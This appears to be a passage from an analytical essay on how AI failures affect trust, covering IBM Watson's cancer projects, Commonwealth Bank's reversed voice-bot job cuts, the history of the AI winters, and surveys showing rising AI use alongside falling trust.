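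In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore gives a harsher explanation: other hospitals did not want the product, and the project was poorly led. The essay is openly hostile, but it quotes a contract term on payment. Once the system was fully operational, the centre would have owed IBM about a third of the value it gained, and at least $450,000 a month. At a minimum of $5.4 million a year, even a system with good test scores could have been a bad purchase.

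The grand promise may have contributed to these problems. A team that has announced a campaign to eradicate cancer is under pressure to extend its system to more types of cancer before doctors have used it for one. But a change of records software could also have hurt a project with modest publicity, so the case does not show that the promise caused the failure.

Failed deployments have had mixed effects on trust. MD Anderson asked for competing bids to continue the work and let earlier suppliers take part, so it had not given up on the technology or formally excluded IBM. Enthusiasm faded elsewhere. MM+M, a trade publication for medical marketing, reports that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson by 2018.

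Oncologists at a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina had seen IBM's Watson on *Jeopardy!* and "assumed it was an answer machine" (Advisory Board, 2021), while IBM's engineers struggled with messy and incomplete genetic data. The centre's former head said the two sides had talked past each other for about a year.

Many hospitals also used a separate product, Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations were based entirely on training by human experts, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies of that product, in which it agreed with doctors in 23% to 96% of cases. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease and where patients could not get the recommended treatments. A hospital with 23%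 agreement had reason to cancel even without the bad news from Houston.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 90 job cuts. It planned to replace 45 of the jobs with an AI voice bot that answers customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot was reducing calls to its staff, by 2,000 a week according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

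The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts, apologised to the employees and let them keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. In *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts*, a spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.

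It is still unclear whether the bot worked, because the bank did not report how many callers the bot helped or how many called again. Both sides' statements about calls could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before, it would have worked as the bank described and the staff would still have been busier.

The bank's figure was also a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. Suppose each call takes a member of staff ten minutes. Then 2,000 calls take 333 hours a week, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. If staff spend only 60% of their paid time on calls, it is about 15 people. To account for all 45 jobs at that rate, the average call would have to last about half an hour:

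$$\frac{45\times38\times0.6}{2{,}000}\approx0.51\text{ hours}$$

The bank may have expected the bot to improve or had other reasons for the cuts. But going by the published figure, management could have cut far too many jobs even if the bot performed exactly as the bank said. The bank admitted misjudging how many staff it needed, but did not admit any fault in the bot.

The bank's managers remained enthusiastic about AI. The same month, the bank announced a partnership with OpenAI, and iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports a later plan to extend an AI agent that directs customers to the right support. *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026) reports that the bank has divided every job into tasks to show employees which other roles they could move into. It also reports that the bank is committing roughly $90 million over three years to its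 workforce plans. Chief executive Matt Comyn called employees' nervousness understandable.

Nobody has published a comparison of employees' trust in the bank before and after the reversal. The union demanded training and a say in how the bank uses AI, but did not oppose the technology itself. An employee could think the voice bot works well and still distrust the next announcement about jobs, because a bot that works well could threaten those jobs.

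### Staff who have been through several failures

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, but in many organisations one disappointing project follows another. Consultants often say that this wears staff down until they ignore new tools. The idea is plausible, and S&P Global found a link between abandoned projects and staff resistance, but the link doesn't show which came first.

Research on organisational change in general offers better evidence. *Haunted by the Past* (Bordia, Restubog and colleagues, 2011) found that employees who thought their employer had handled earlier changes badly trusted it less, were more cynical about new changes and were more likely to leave. The studies did not involve AI. Employees who are already unhappy may also remember past changes as worse than they were.

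After failed deployments, staff may lose trust in the technology or in the people who choose it. If pilots fail because managers keep buying tools for problems nobody has, a better model will not help. A consultant who arrives after several failures could ask the staff to describe the last one. If they mention wrong answers, a test on their own cases may change their minds, but if they mention promised training that never came, management has to fix that first.

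Organisations sometimes react too little to failure. More than 100 were still using the first version of the Epic sepsis model four years after the poor results from Michigan made headlines. Replacing software is expensive, and some of those hospitals may have had better results locally, so continued use does not prove that their doctors trusted it.

### Whether overpromising caused the AI winters

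The strongest version of the argument is that broken promises can ruin a whole research field. On this account, AI researchers promised too much in the 1950s and 1960s, so funders withdrew in the 1970s, and the same thing happened in the late 1980s.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill accepted work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but judged that research meant to connect the two, especially on robots, had fallen far short of its promises. A central objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among 10 options at each of 5 steps has to search 100,000 sequences, but one with 20 steps has to search 100 billion billion. Methods that solved small puzzles therefore failed on realistic problems. After the report, British funding shrank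 and only a few universities kept substantial research groups.

In *What Is Science For?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) doubts that disappointment explains the Lighthill report. Lighthill had argued throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, and the council had steered the supposedly independent review from the start. American funding also changed for other reasons. A 1969 amendment required the US Department of Defense, the main sponsor of AI research, to support only work with a direct military purpose, a restriction that affected many other fields too.

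Another historian, Thomas Haigh, questions whether the field collapsed in the 1970s in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). Some laboratories lost funding, but the AI community overall continued to grow. If Haigh is right, the collapse whose cause people have debated was mostly local.

Before the decline of AI in the late 1980s, companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for a programming language popular in AI. In 1984, at a conference panel called *The Dark Ages of AI*, researchers including Drew McDermott warned that expectations had risen so high that a backlash could follow. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987.

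Inflated promises had helped create the market for Lisp machines, which collapsed partly because ordinary workstations could by then run the same programs for less money. A buyer who switched to a cheaper computer had not necessarily lost faith in the technology. Expert systems themselves were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their rules did not cover, but many companies kept using rule-based software without calling it AI.

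Overpromising probably made both declines worse, because funders could point to predictions that had not come true. But researchers who promised less would still have run into the combinatorial explosion and the cost of maintaining rules. They might also have received less money in the first place, and so had less to lose. The loss of support was not permanent. In 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, Britain launched the Alvey programme, a large computing initiative that included AI, mainly because Japan had announced its own project and made extravagant promises for it.

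### Public opinion and rising use

Surveys of the public often measure something other than trust in performance. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Respondents could be more concerned because chatbots give wrong answers or because their answers are good enough to replace an employee.

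The timing at least partly supports the second explanation. Most of the increase in Pew's figures came between 2022 and 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT, when many people first saw an AI system do something impressive. A series of failures is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly. People had more faith in the systems' technical ability than in their safety. In the countries the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen and worry had risen while more people adopted the technology.

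Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* found that 46% of software developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, while 33% trusted it. Yet 84% used such tools or planned to, up from 76%. The most common frustration, which 66% mentioned, was output that is almost right. Developers see the errors themselves, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did, but most have kept using the tools. Newer models make fewer errors, so the 2025 figures may no longer describe developers' opinions.

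Publicised failures have not stopped people from adopting AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, after years of news stories about invented facts and cancelled projects. Adoption might have been faster without these failures, though, and many chatbot users have probably never heard of the cancer project in Houston.

Rising use does not show that people believe the output, though. Suppose someone needs 10 minutes to write a paragraph by hand and 1 minute to get one from a chatbot and check it. If the chatbot's paragraph is good enough with probability $p$, and the person writes it by hand whenever it isn't, the average time is

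$$1+10(1-p)$$

which is less than 10 minutes whenever $p$ is above 10%. A sensible person could use the chatbot every day while expecting it to fail most of the time. If checking takes 8 minutes, the chatbot has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be worth using. People can therefore use AI heavily for drafts and avoid it for legal advice without changing their opinion of its accuracy.

How often people check a system's answers before acting on them is a better measure of their trust than how often they use it. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. Some people who say in surveys that they distrust AI may therefore trust it too much in practice.
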